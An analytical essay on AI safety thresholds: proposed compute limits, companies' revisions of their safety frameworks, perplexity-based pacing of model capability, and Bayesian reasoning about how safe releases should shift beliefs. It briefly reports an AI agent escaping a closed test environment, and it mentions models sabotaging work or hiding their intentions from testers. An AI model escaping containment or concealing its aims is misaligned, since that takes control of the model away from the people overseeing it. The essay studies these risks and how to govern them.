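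In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares propose making it illegal to own more computing power than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 unless international inspectors monitor it. They say a low limit is safest because nobody knows where the danger begins. Nvidia's H100 performs about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, so eight of them running at 40% efficiency for a year would perform about 10²³ FLOP. Meta used 16,000 of these chips to train a single model in 2024.

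| Limit | Line | Models already past it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, 2023 | More powerful than GPT-4 | None public | No general pause followed |
| The Future Society, 2023 | 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP | GPT-3, Llama 2-70B, GPT-4 | Proposal only |
| Stop AI, date unknown | 10²³ FLOP, unconfirmed | Same, if written in 2023 or later | No longer on its website |
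| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ FLOP | GPT-4 | In force |
| SB 1047, 2024 | 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million | None known | Vetoed |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025 | Eight top chips of 2024, unmonitored | All frontier models | Proposal only |

The limits do not form a rising series, contrary to the critics described in Astral Codex Ten, who say that safety advocates panicked about 10²³ FLOP, then 10²⁴, then 10²⁵. Two limits from 2024 differ by a factor of ten, and the newest of the six is among the lowest. The six limits also come from different authors, who wanted different things to happen above them. To show that the threshold moved, a critic would need the same person or group to set a limit, see models pass it safely, and then set a higher one for the same purpose, and none of these cases shows that.

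### How likely must the harm be?

Proponents are right that a precautionary limit is not a prediction, just as a doctor who advises against an untested dose is not predicting that it will kill. But anyone who backs a limit is still committed to some minimum probability of harm, which a simple calculation can roughly estimate.

Let *p* be the probability that, without the limit, models above it would cause a catastrophe during the period it covers. Let *L* be the loss from that catastrophe, *e* the share of the risk that the limit would remove, and *C* the loss from the limit itself, including lost or delayed benefits. The limit is worth having if *p* × *e* × *L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently, if *p* is greater than *C* / (*e* × *L*).

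Suppose a six-month pause costs the world $500 billion and removes a tenth of the risk. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, and each life counts as $1 million, the loss is $8 quadrillion. The pause is worthwhile if *p*, the chance of catastrophe without it, is above about 0.06%, or one in 1,600. So someone could sign the letter while being 99.9% sure that the models it would have stopped were harmless.

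The minimum probability depends on what the limit requires. With the same loss and the same share of risk removed, a testing rule that costs $50 million is justified if the chance of catastrophe is just one in 16 million. A worldwide limit on chips would be far more expensive. If it cost $50 trillion over its lifetime and removed half the risk, its supporters would need to believe the chance of catastrophe was above 1.25%. Yudkowsky and Soares think the chance is much higher, so their limit makes sense given their beliefs, but a reader who accepts only that catastrophe is conceivable has no reason to support it.

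The calculation is also a weak argument for precaution on its own, because when the loss is as large as human extinction, almost any probability will justify almost any limit. The same calculation would have supported a pause on GPT-2, or on any technology for which someone can describe a path to extinction. Beyond the size of the loss, anyone arguing for a limit needs a reason to think the probability is one in a thousand rather than one in a billion, and should expect critics to ask for it.

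A limit may also make sense when the next model carries almost no risk. For example, one of Yudkowsky's reasons for stopping in 2023 was that stopping would be harder later, once businesses depended on AI. On that view, *p* includes the risk from everything that follows from not stopping now, so one safe release hardly lowers it.

A low limit is a false alarm if its author believed that harm just above the line was likely and no harm followed. It can also be one if the author's stated reason already conflicted with experience when they wrote it. The lower bound of 10²³ FLOP comes closest to the second case. A critic summarised The Future Society's category as models that could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. By then the public had been using GPT-3, a model of that size, for three years. The writer who collected the alleged failed predictions thought the lower bound was a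 mistake.

The chip limit is just as low, but it was set that way to leave a margin, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power. It was not based on a belief that existing models could kill everyone. A critic can still call the margin far too wide for the burden it imposes. The safety of GPT-3 does not settle that objection, which depends on how fast methods will improve and where the danger threshold lies.

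### Thresholds that companies wrote down

AI companies' safety frameworks are a better place to look for thresholds that moved, because the companies published the thresholds in advance. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how a developer names capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, such as helping people make biological weapons, then tests each model for them. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, eleven other companies have followed.

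Most of these thresholds are below the danger threshold. A model that crosses one of them gets stricter safeguards. Several concern what people might do with the model rather than what it might do by itself.

The method can work without changing the threshold. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the threshold. It could deploy a model above the threshold only with stricter safeguards and after a further assessment. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give people dangerous help with such weapons. The model's *System card* records that Anthropic therefore released it under the stricter safeguards. This followed the policy and left the threshold unchanged.

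Anthropic's public log of revisions shows that the company did loosen a security standard it was about to apply, on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2026). The old standard did not require Anthropic to protect the model's weights against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new one extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders.

#### Automated research

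Anthropic has changed its thresholds for autonomous AI several times. In October 2024, a "checkpoint" replaced its threshold for AI that can copy itself and survive independently. The old threshold would have automatically triggered stronger safeguards if reached, while the checkpoint would lead to more testing and faster preparation. In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two. An AI would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress.

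On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but said that confidently ruling out that it had was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than the company would like. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

The entry-level test is missing from the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. A model now crosses the research threshold in one of two ways:

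- It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
- AI capabilities are advancing at twice the rate expected without AI's help, and twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

Replacing the whole research staff is harder than replacing a junior member of it. A separate threshold, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, covers part of what the old entry-level test covered. It applies to AI that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with irreversible effects. It could in principle apply earlier than the old test did, but it is vaguer, so outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a model has crossed it.

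In April, Anthropic clarified that doubling the rate of progress means doubling the overall growth of AI capabilities. Some readers of version 3.0 had thought it might mean doubling researchers' productivity. If better methods and more computing power normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, the doubled rate would produce an 81-fold gain, which is two ordinary years of progress in one. Doubling productivity may not achieve that, so Anthropic chose the more demanding reading.

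METR's November estimate of Anthropic's progress, about twice the historical rate, is close to this threshold's second condition. It does not show that Anthropic has met the condition, because the estimate is uncertain and Anthropic's rule compares progress with the fastest earlier period over at least three model generations. If later measurements confirm the doubling, Anthropic will have to declare that it has crossed the threshold or explain why it has not.

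#### Chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for these weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known types of weapon with catastrophic potential. The higher one concerns novel weapons, and Anthropic rewrote it on 26 May 2026.

ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of company policies, compares the old and new versions of the threshold. The old one concerned help for moderately resourced teams that had expert support. Under the new one, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new test looks harder to meet, because a model could greatly help a moderately resourced team without being able to replace a leading specialist.

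Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 came two days later, but the company did not consider that model more capable than its best existing one. The revision mattered more in June, when Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5. It judged the model to be below the higher threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. That finding might well have put the model over the threshold under the old wording, as ConductAtlas reports it.

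This is the clearest sign of a company raising a threshold as its models came near it, but it does not prove that Anthropic changed the wording to avoid finding that they had crossed it. The company said it wanted to track the real threat more closely, and it published the change before it released Mythos 5. Still, "not crossed" does not mean the same thing in results from before and after May.

Later models have stayed between the two thresholds. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having the lower capability but not the higher one, and in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 it treated that model as reaching the lower threshold too. MCNAIR independently reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1 and pointed out that the finding that it was below the higher threshold depended heavily on labour-intensive tests with people. In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos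 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a sudden jump in capability beforehand.

#### Promises and rival companies

Version 3.0 also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did. It now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to doing the latter alone. It argues that if careful developers stop while others go on, the least careful will set the pace. GovAI, a research organisation, thinks it is better on balance to be honest about this than to keep commitments the company would not follow. That may be so, but a weaker promise gives the public less protection even if the threshold has not moved.

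OpenAI made similar changes in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, published on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3. It stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. Under the first version, a model reached the "High" level for weapons if it could help an expert develop a novel threat or enable someone with basic training to create a known one. The second version kept only the second criterion at that level and left novel threats to the higher "Critical" level. OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The new threshold still had an effect, because in July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biology as a precaution.

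Google DeepMind has expanded its safety framework in some ways and may have loosened it in others. It published the Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and by September 2025 had added levels for deceptive AI and harmful manipulation. It also said it had sharpened its existing definitions to pick out the most serious threats, which can let through some models that a broader definition would have caught.

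On this evidence, developers have revised their thresholds more visibly than the campaigners whom critics usually accuse of doing so. Developers also have a commercial reason to raise their thresholds, since crossing one adds costs and can delay a release.

### Limits designed to move

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* that keeping people in control is a reason both to build AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They proposed limits that would loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI says it had already paused training and testing of its most capable models that September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment.

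Raising a limit under such a rule is different from changing the rule. Suppose a developer promises not to pass a certain level until its monitoring can catch a given share of hidden misbehaviour. The developer keeps its promise if it meets that target before passing the level, but it changes the rule if it reaches the level, misses the target and then lowers the target. In either case, a safe release would not be enough to justify raising the limit, because the rule requires evidence about safeguards.

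Altman and Brockman have not yet given the details needed to tell these cases apart. They say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But they do not say where it should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of a limit with no number, though companies could still agree on a number.

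OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which its chief scientist had proposed eight days earlier. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from learning to predict text, so developers should measure how well each model does that. To calculate perplexity, they take text the model has not seen and record the probability *pᵢ* that the model gave to each successive word or word fragment. The loss is the average of −ln *pᵢ*, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average, where *e* here is the mathematical constant. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely options.

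Perplexity can change slowly for years and then quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used OpenAI's figures for 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the first rate, models would take four and a half years to reach a limit 0.1 below their current loss, compared with less than eight months at the second.

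Nobody knows where on this scale the danger threshold lies. Yudkowsky responded to the graph by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score, as quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The same article notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though they were released almost three years apart. A 2023 agreement between companies to go no lower than GPT-4's perplexity would therefore have done little to stop OpenAI from building GPT-5.2, which the pause letter's signatories would surely have counted as a more powerful system.

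Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for results such as solved problems and working code. Perplexity measures the model before that stage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability.

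Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, because he thinks the industry must avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, and a limit on loss would give companies a reason to do more reinforcement learning, despite the alignment problems it brings. Companies could also keep discovering better training methods in the meantime and use them once the limit rose.

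Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree with much of this but would still welcome the limit. They add that companies could game the measure. In their deliberately silly example, a company trains a model never to produce the letter Z. The model's perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, but the model could still be extremely capable. They think competent auditors would catch the obvious tricks and companies could improve a flawed standard over time.

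Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that reinforcement learning and similar methods could already turn existing models into a superhuman AI researcher. That AI could then help build smarter ones while the agreed limit stayed the same.

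## When is it reasonable to move the threshold after a safe model?

Under OpenAI's proposed rule, a safe release would not be enough to justify raising a limit. But anyone who thought the model might cause a catastrophe has to raise their estimate of where the danger begins if none follows. How far they should raise it, and how much confidence they should lose, depends on what they believed before the release. To keep the arithmetic simple, the examples below put the threshold at the first model generation that would cause a catastrophe.

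### The rising dose

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, imagines a doctor whose patient wants to take 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it anyway and is fine. The doctor then advises against going any higher, but the patient takes 250 mg and later 500 mg without ill effects. The patient, who by now thinks the doctor is a fraud who has been wrong three times, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

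A doctor who warns against an untested dose is taking a precaution, not predicting harm, so the warning isn't proved wrong if the dose turns out to be safe. Alexander thinks the same is true of people who want developers to test each larger class of AI models for danger. The first few checks will probably find nothing, but a tenth check may still be worth making.

Alexander uses the war in Ukraine to illustrate how much trust people should lose when their warnings haven't come true. Some commentators argued that people who feared escalation had been proved wrong, because Russia had not started a world war when the United States supplied rocket launchers, then missiles, then F-16s. Alexander compares two theories, which he considers equally likely at the start. In the first, each new type of weapon carries a 2% chance of a Russian nuclear strike, and in the second it carries none. The chance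 of three deliveries without a strike is 0.98³, or about 0.941, if the first theory is true, and 1 if the second is. After three such deliveries, the probability of the first theory is therefore 0.941 / (0.941 + 1), or 48.5%, which is only 1.5 percentage points lower than before.

Alexander also describes Penny Panic, who should lose people's trust. Before every election, she warns that the Republicans will make themselves dictators if they win. They win, nothing of the kind happens, and she repeats the warning. She cannot use the doctor's defence. Larger doses are more dangerous than smaller ones, and even water is toxic at some dose, but nothing makes a dictatorship more likely with each election until it becomes certain. Alexander advises starting with a fixed chance of dictatorship per term and changing it only on new evidence. The defence therefore works for AI only to the extent that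 risk rises from one model to the next, as it does with larger doses of the drug.

### Four safe generations

Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that no generation of AI will ever cause a catastrophe, and spreads the other 80% evenly over the next ten generations, with 8% on each. Developers then release four generations safely. That rules out four of the ten places, which held 32% between them. What remains is 20% for no threshold and 48% for generations 5 to 10, or 68% in total. Dividing by 68% gives the new probabilities:

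- The chance that a threshold exists is 48/68, or 70.6%, down from 80%.
- If it exists, its expected place is the average of 5 to 10, which is 7.5, up from 5.5.
- The hazard, meaning the chance that the next generation is the catastrophic one given that all earlier ones were not, is 8/68, or 11.8%, up from 8%.

This person has to raise the threshold, because leaving it at 5.5 would mean still counting generations they have seen to be safe. But they must also become both less sure that a threshold exists and more worried about the next release.

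People find this combination hard to grasp. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, posed the same problem with a lost letter. It had an 80% chance of being in a desk, and was equally likely to be in any of the desk's eight drawers. With a starting probability *L* and *n* drawers, *i* of which have turned out to be empty, the chances are:

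- *L*(*n* − *i*) / (*n* − *iL*) that the letter is in the desk
- *L* / (*n* − *iL*) that it is in the next drawer

After four empty drawers, the chance that the item is in the desk has fallen to 67%, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. The formulas give the AI figures above when there are ten drawers instead of eight.

Falk and colleagues gave 61 students two questions each, some about the desk and some about waiting for a late bus. Thirty-five students saw that the overall chance falls and 27 that the immediate chance rises, but only 12 saw both. In about two-thirds of the answers, students assumed that one of the two probabilities stays constant. One student insisted that the chance of the letter being in the desk was "80%, and that's it!" A proponent who starts from the beliefs above and is still 80% sure of a threshold after four safe generations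 makes the same mistake. Leaving the hazard at 8% is the opposite mistake, because it holds the immediate chance constant instead of the overall one.

The researchers then gave the desk two locked drawers to represent the chance that the letter was somewhere else. A third of a new group of 54 people solved this version numerically, although nobody in the first group had solved the original. Perhaps people need a reminder that there may be nothing to find.

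The loss of confidence follows from a rule that Yudkowsky himself set out years before the dispute. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007), he explains that the average of a person's possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, must equal what they believe now. For a hypothesis *H* and a possible observation *E*:

P(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) × P(*E*) + P(*H* | not *E*) × P(not *E*)

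In the AI example, *H* is that a threshold exists and *E* is that the first generation proves safe, which has a 92% chance. A catastrophe would raise belief in the threshold from 80% to 100%. A safe release must then lower it to 78.3%, because 0.92 × 78.3% + 0.08 × 100% = 80%. The drop is small because the person expected the model to be safe. But a proponent who would treat a catastrophe as proof of the threshold must treat a safe release as some evidence against it, unless they were certain that this model would be safe.

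It is worse to become more confident of danger because nothing has happened. Yudkowsky's companion essay, *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007), quotes Earl Warren, a California politician and later Chief Justice of the United States. In February 1942 Warren told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". Someone would be reasoning the same way about AI if they took bad behaviour as proof that a model was dangerous, but also took good behaviour as proof that it was hiding its intentions.

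### When the danger is always ten generations away

Someone with a simple, consistent belief can always expect the danger to lie a fixed distance beyond the newest model, a pattern critics find suspicious. Suppose they believe each new generation has a 10% chance of being the catastrophic one, however many safe ones came before it. The expected wait is then 1/0.1, or ten generations, and it is still ten after each safe release. Without changing their mind, they expect the catastrophe at generation 10 to begin with, at generation 14 after four safe releases, and at generation 15 after five.

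Someone who puts the hazard at 10% per generation cannot reasonably keep that estimate forever if every model proves safe. If the hazard is 10%, the chance of ten safe generations in a row is 35%, and the chance of 44 in a row is below 1%. Anyone who still says 10% after 44 safe generations has to believe that something very unlikely has happened.

Other beliefs produce other patterns. The table shows how four safe generations change each of four beliefs.

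| Belief at the start | Chance that a threshold exists | Hazard of the next generation | Expected distance, in generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% on each of generations 1 to 10, 20% on no threshold | 80% → 70.6% | 8% → 11.8% | 5.5 → 3.5 |
| 13.3% on each of generations 5 to 10, 20% on no threshold | 80% → 80% | 0% → 13.3% | 7.5 → 3.5 |
| 10% hazard for every generation | 100% → 100% | 10% → 10% | 10 → 10 |
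| Hazard is either 20% or 2% for every generation, with even odds | 100% → 100% | 11% → 7.5% | 27.5 → 36.2 |

The second row describes a proponent who was sure that the first four generations were too weak to be dangerous. This person learns nothing from the safety of those models, so the threshold stays where it was and the models get closer to it. The person in the last row does not know how risky the technology is. Safe releases are evidence for the lower hazard, so the threshold moves away faster than the models advance. After four releases, this person could reasonably say that the danger is further off than it seemed at the start.

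Steady movement in one direction is not a sign of bad reasoning either. Lewis (2023) argues in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that only the average of the possible revisions has to be zero. A forecaster can therefore expect to make many small revisions one way if there is also a small chance of a large one the other way. Lewis is replying to the view, held by many people, that a rational forecaster would foresee the next revision and make it straight away, as when Yudkowsky once wrote that a good forecaster's beliefs should look like a random walk.

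For example, someone who gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election might move to 63% on good news and 54% on bad news. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the expected forecast is still 60%, but this person will usually move up. The same happens when people forecast whether something will occur before a deadline. If a war has a constant chance of breaking out each month, the forecast should fall a little every month without war.

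In the ten-generation example, a person who is sure that a threshold exists initially estimates it at generation 5.5, on average. There is a 90% chance that the first model proves safe and the estimate rises to 6, and a 10% chance that the threshold turns out to be at generation 1. Since 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5, the starting estimate was fair, even though the person could have predicted that it would probably rise.

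This defence only works for people who gave later generations some probability from the start. Someone who puts 80% on the threshold being at the next generation and 20% on there being no threshold should conclude that there is none if that generation proves safe. If they instead move the 80% to the following generation, they are changing their beliefs to save their prediction of a threshold, which philosophers call an ad hoc revision. An onlooker who hears only "not this one, the next one" can't tell this person from someone with a constant 10% hazard, unless the onlooker saw the probabilities beforehand. Lewis also points out that you can't tell from a single question whether a forecaster revises too slowly. That takes a record of many questions, which shows whether things the forecaster called 80% likely happened about 80% of the time.

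A release is also evidence about how capable AI has become. Many people became much more worried about AI after trying GPT-4, which harmed nobody. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, thinks this is reasonable if the model surprised them, but that people who already expected such progress should have been worried in advance. If they now put the chance of doom at 1%, they should see at most a 50% chance that their estimate will ever rise to 2%, and at most a 10% chance that it will ever rise to 10%.

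Carlsmith nevertheless allows that some sensible people should expect to grow more worried. In one example, a forecaster gives an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If they put the chance of doom at 50% with a model that smart and 10% without one, their overall estimate is 42%. They therefore have an 80% chance of seeing a scary smart GPT-6 and raising their estimate to 50%. The model's capability raises their estimate, whereas Warren treated safety itself as a bad sign. The lack of a catastrophe, taken alone, can only lower the estimate or leave it unchanged.

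### How much credibility a safe release costs

A safe release is also evidence about how far to trust the person who gave the warning. Suppose a forecaster gave a particular model a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, and a rival said there was no risk. The forecaster gave the safe result a probability of 1 − *p*, and the rival gave it 1. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds favoring the forecaster over the rival by 1 − *p*. The next table starts from even odds and assumes that the forecaster gives the same probability for every release.

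| Probability given each time | Trust after 1 safe release | After 3 | After 10 | Releases until trust is below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49.5% | 48.5% | 45% | 109 |
| 40% | 37.5% | 17.8% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 90% | 9.1% | 0.1% | almost 0 | 1 |

"They have been wrong every time" means very little unless we know what probability the forecaster gave. If Yudkowsky's unstated figure for GPT-5 was 1%, the model's safety should barely affect his credibility, but if it was 45%, it nearly halves the odds that he is right. In an extreme example from Alexander, someone who thinks a dictatorship is almost impossible hears Penny put the chance at 90%, trusts her judgement as much as their own, and settles on 45%. After three terms without a dictatorship, their estimate should fall to 0.09%.

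The rule penalises the whole forecast, but a forecast usually has more than one part. A forecaster might put the chance that the next model overpowers people at 40% by giving a 50% chance that it will be able to, and an 80% chance that it would if it could. If tests show that the model is far too weak, its weakness fully explains the safe result. The result is then no evidence about the second estimate, and the forecaster can keep applying that estimate to stronger models. Proponents can fairly make this argument only about models that really were too weak, and it becomes harder to make as models improve.

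Few critics say the risk is exactly zero. If a critic puts it at *r*, the multiplier is (1 − *p*) / (1 − *r*), which is closer to 1, so a safe release is even weaker evidence for choosing between the critic and the person who put it at *p*.

A run of safe releases can also make a critic look wiser than they are. Lewis imagines ten events that each have a 90% chance of happening, and a forecaster who says 99% for all of them. If nine happen and one doesn't, the forecaster looks better than everyone else on those nine, but their overall Brier score is about 9% worse than that of someone who said 90% throughout. Similarly, if the true risk from each model is 2%, then on every release until a model proves dangerous, a critic who says zero will score better than a proponent who says 2%.

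### Does a threshold have to exist?

The doctor knows that some dose is deadly. Alexander similarly says it would be surprising if AI in the year 2500 still could not hack important systems or help terrorists. That is hard to dispute, but it is a claim about capability. The catastrophic-risk argument also assumes that an AI would turn its abilities against people, and no level of capability guarantees that. A drug's toxicity rises with the dose regardless of anyone's intentions, whereas a very capable AI with the right goals might be less dangerous than a clumsy one.

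The drug analogy would work if Soares is right about the sharp left turn, in which good behaviour learned in training stops holding once an AI becomes capable enough. Danger would then depend on capability, as a drug's danger depends on its dose. But the sharp left turn is one of the main claims in dispute, so a proponent who uses the analogy to defend moving the threshold assumes much of what they need to prove. To someone who doubts the sharp left turn, misalignment looks more like Penny's dictatorship, a possibility whose probability is unknown and need not grow with each release.

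Even the claim about capability is somewhat doubtful, because the threshold depends partly on people's defences. A reader of Alexander's essay argued that many defenders with slightly weaker AIs could probably stop one attacker with a stronger AI, if they had practised on earlier attacks. Another replied that the defenders would be rival companies and hostile governments, whose own AIs might not be reliable. Both have a point, but neither suggested a way to measure the balance between attackers and defenders.

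The probability that people initially give to "no threshold" therefore matters a great deal, and safe releases change it slowly. Suppose a critic gives a 30% chance that a threshold exists, spread evenly over ten generations at 3% each. After four safe generations, the critic's figure is 20.5% and the hazard for the next generation is 3.4%. The proponent who started at 80% is at 70.6%. They are still about 50 percentage points apart, as they were before the four releases. Both have reasoned correctly, and both can say that events went as they expected.

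Another reader asked how high a dose, repeated how many times, should convince the doctor that the drug was harmless all along. Someone answered with the example of a person who is 99% sure that an event will happen on one of the next 1,000 days, each equally likely. After one day without the event, their belief hardly changes, but after 990 such days they should think there is about a 50% chance that it will happen. Alexander replied that if Fidel Castro had reached 110, people should still have thought him mortal, but if he had reached 150, they should have begun to wonder.

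Both answers need a schedule for judging when the event is overdue. Insurers have one for human lifespans, but nobody has one for AI. The reader who pressed Alexander on this was told that the mathematics is the same, but that a forecaster first has to choose a scale, such as years, computing power or quantity of training data.

Someone's schedule of probabilities determines when they should give up the idea of a threshold. The person who put 8% on each of ten generations should think a threshold less likely than not after eight safe ones, and should drop the idea after ten. Another person might be 80% sure there is a threshold and think that, if there is one, each new generation has a 10% chance of reaching it given that all earlier ones were safe, however many there have been. That person should fall below 50% after 14 safe generations. OpenAI took about seven and a half years to go four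 generations, from GPT-2 to GPT-6, so 14 would take about 25 years at that pace. If the chance were 2% per generation, it would take 69 generations. A critic can reasonably ask a proponent which of these schedules is closest to their view. If the proponent has no answer, no number of safe models would oblige them to change their mind.

### Is survival evidence?

Some researchers would object to counting safe releases as evidence of safety. If a model had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it, so people will always find that every model so far has been survivable, however dangerous AI is. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) made this argument about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes in *Anthropic Shadow*, concluding that estimates based on the historical record systematically understate the risk of events that would have left no observers. Tegmark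 and Bostrom had argued similarly in 2005 that the Earth's survival to date could not, by itself, rule out that a typical region of the universe is sterilised every thousand years.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues against this reasoning, which would let proponents ignore every safe release. Thomas says that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, whether or not they could easily have had different evidence.

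In the original argument's numerical example, there is a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption before each generation of people, and life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Survivors will find that eruptions came before only about one generation in 11, although the true rate is 5.5 times as high. Thomas accepts the calculation but says that it leaves out how unlikely the survivors were to exist. At those rates, each generation has a 55% chance of escaping a fatal eruption, so only about one history in 400 would last ten generations. Long survival is therefore strong evidence that the rate is low. This evidence cancels the bias that Ćirković and colleagues describe, so the observed rate is a fair guide to the true one.

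Thomas adds a thought experiment in which Jack lives on Earth, where a supervolcano could have ended all life, and Jill lives on Mars, which faces no such risk. Jill learns all about the Earth's history. She could have discovered that life there had ended, so nobody would object if she took its survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything about the Earth that Jill knows. The only difference is that each knows which of the two they are, which has no bearing on volcanoes, so if Jill may draw this conclusion, Jack may too.

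People who find the shadow convincing often think of a fishing net. A net with six-inch holes catches only large fish, so its catch is no evidence about whether the pond has small ones. Thomas replies that this depends on why the net has those holes. If its maker designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that the pond has no small fish. Humanity's existence is like this second net, because it would be less likely if fatal disasters were common. An earlier post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, makes a similar case with an imagined planet where the colour of the sky depends on past catastrophes. Observers who already have the full historical record learn nothing more about the risk from the sky's colour.

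Thomas admits that part of this depends on the contested question of when people should match their beliefs to known chances if the outcome affects how many people exist. Still, the argument from Jack and Jill is hard to reject. A Martian who watched developers release one frontier model after another would count each safe release as some evidence against the danger, and people on Earth should do the same.

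Thomas's result helps critics less than they might hope, because it becomes strong only after many trials and there have been only a handful of model generations. If every generation carried a 13% risk of killing everyone, the chance of getting through five would still be about one half. A second problem, unrelated to who is left to observe the result, is that Thomas's volcanoes erupt at a constant rate, while in the catastrophic-risk argument the hazard depends on capability. A safe weak model may therefore be little evidence about a strong one.

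### What a false alarm costs

When people talk about crying wolf over AI, they usually mean that someone was openly alarmed and then nothing bad happened, not that the person was lying, as the boy was in the fable. The calculation that can justify a precautionary limit can also justify a warning. If losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as responding to a false alarm, a warning is worth giving whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%. A village that follows this rule can accept up to 99 false alarms for each real attack it prevents, so an honest and sensible lookout can be wrong most of the time.

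Many people behave as though anyone who warns of a danger gets only one chance to be right. Someone who sees a real risk may then keep quiet until the evidence is overwhelming, for fear of embarrassing everyone who shares the worry. Successful warnings can make this problem worse, because if people act on a warning and prevent the disaster, those who weren't paying attention will remember only that somebody predicted trouble and none came.

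An alarm also burdens the shepherd's neighbours, who have to drop their work and run up the hill for sheep that aren't theirs. Suppose losing the flock would be a hundred times as bad for the shepherd as a false alarm, but only ten times as bad for the neighbours. Then the shepherd should call out when the risk is above 1%, while the neighbours should come only when it is above 10%. Between those levels, the shepherd is right to shout even though the neighbours are right to stay at home. After 20 false alarms, they may ignore the next one even if there is a wolf. A shepherd who understands this will weigh the lost attention before each warning, and may keep quiet about some risks that would otherwise justify one.

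The same conflict arises over AI. An investor, a patient waiting for a new medicine and a researcher who expects extinction will weigh a six-month delay very differently. They could agree on the probability of a catastrophe and still disagree about whether a warning was worth acting on. The fable simplifies this conflict, because the wolf threatens only the flock, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill the neighbours too. If they believed the warning, they would see the stakes much more as the shepherd does.

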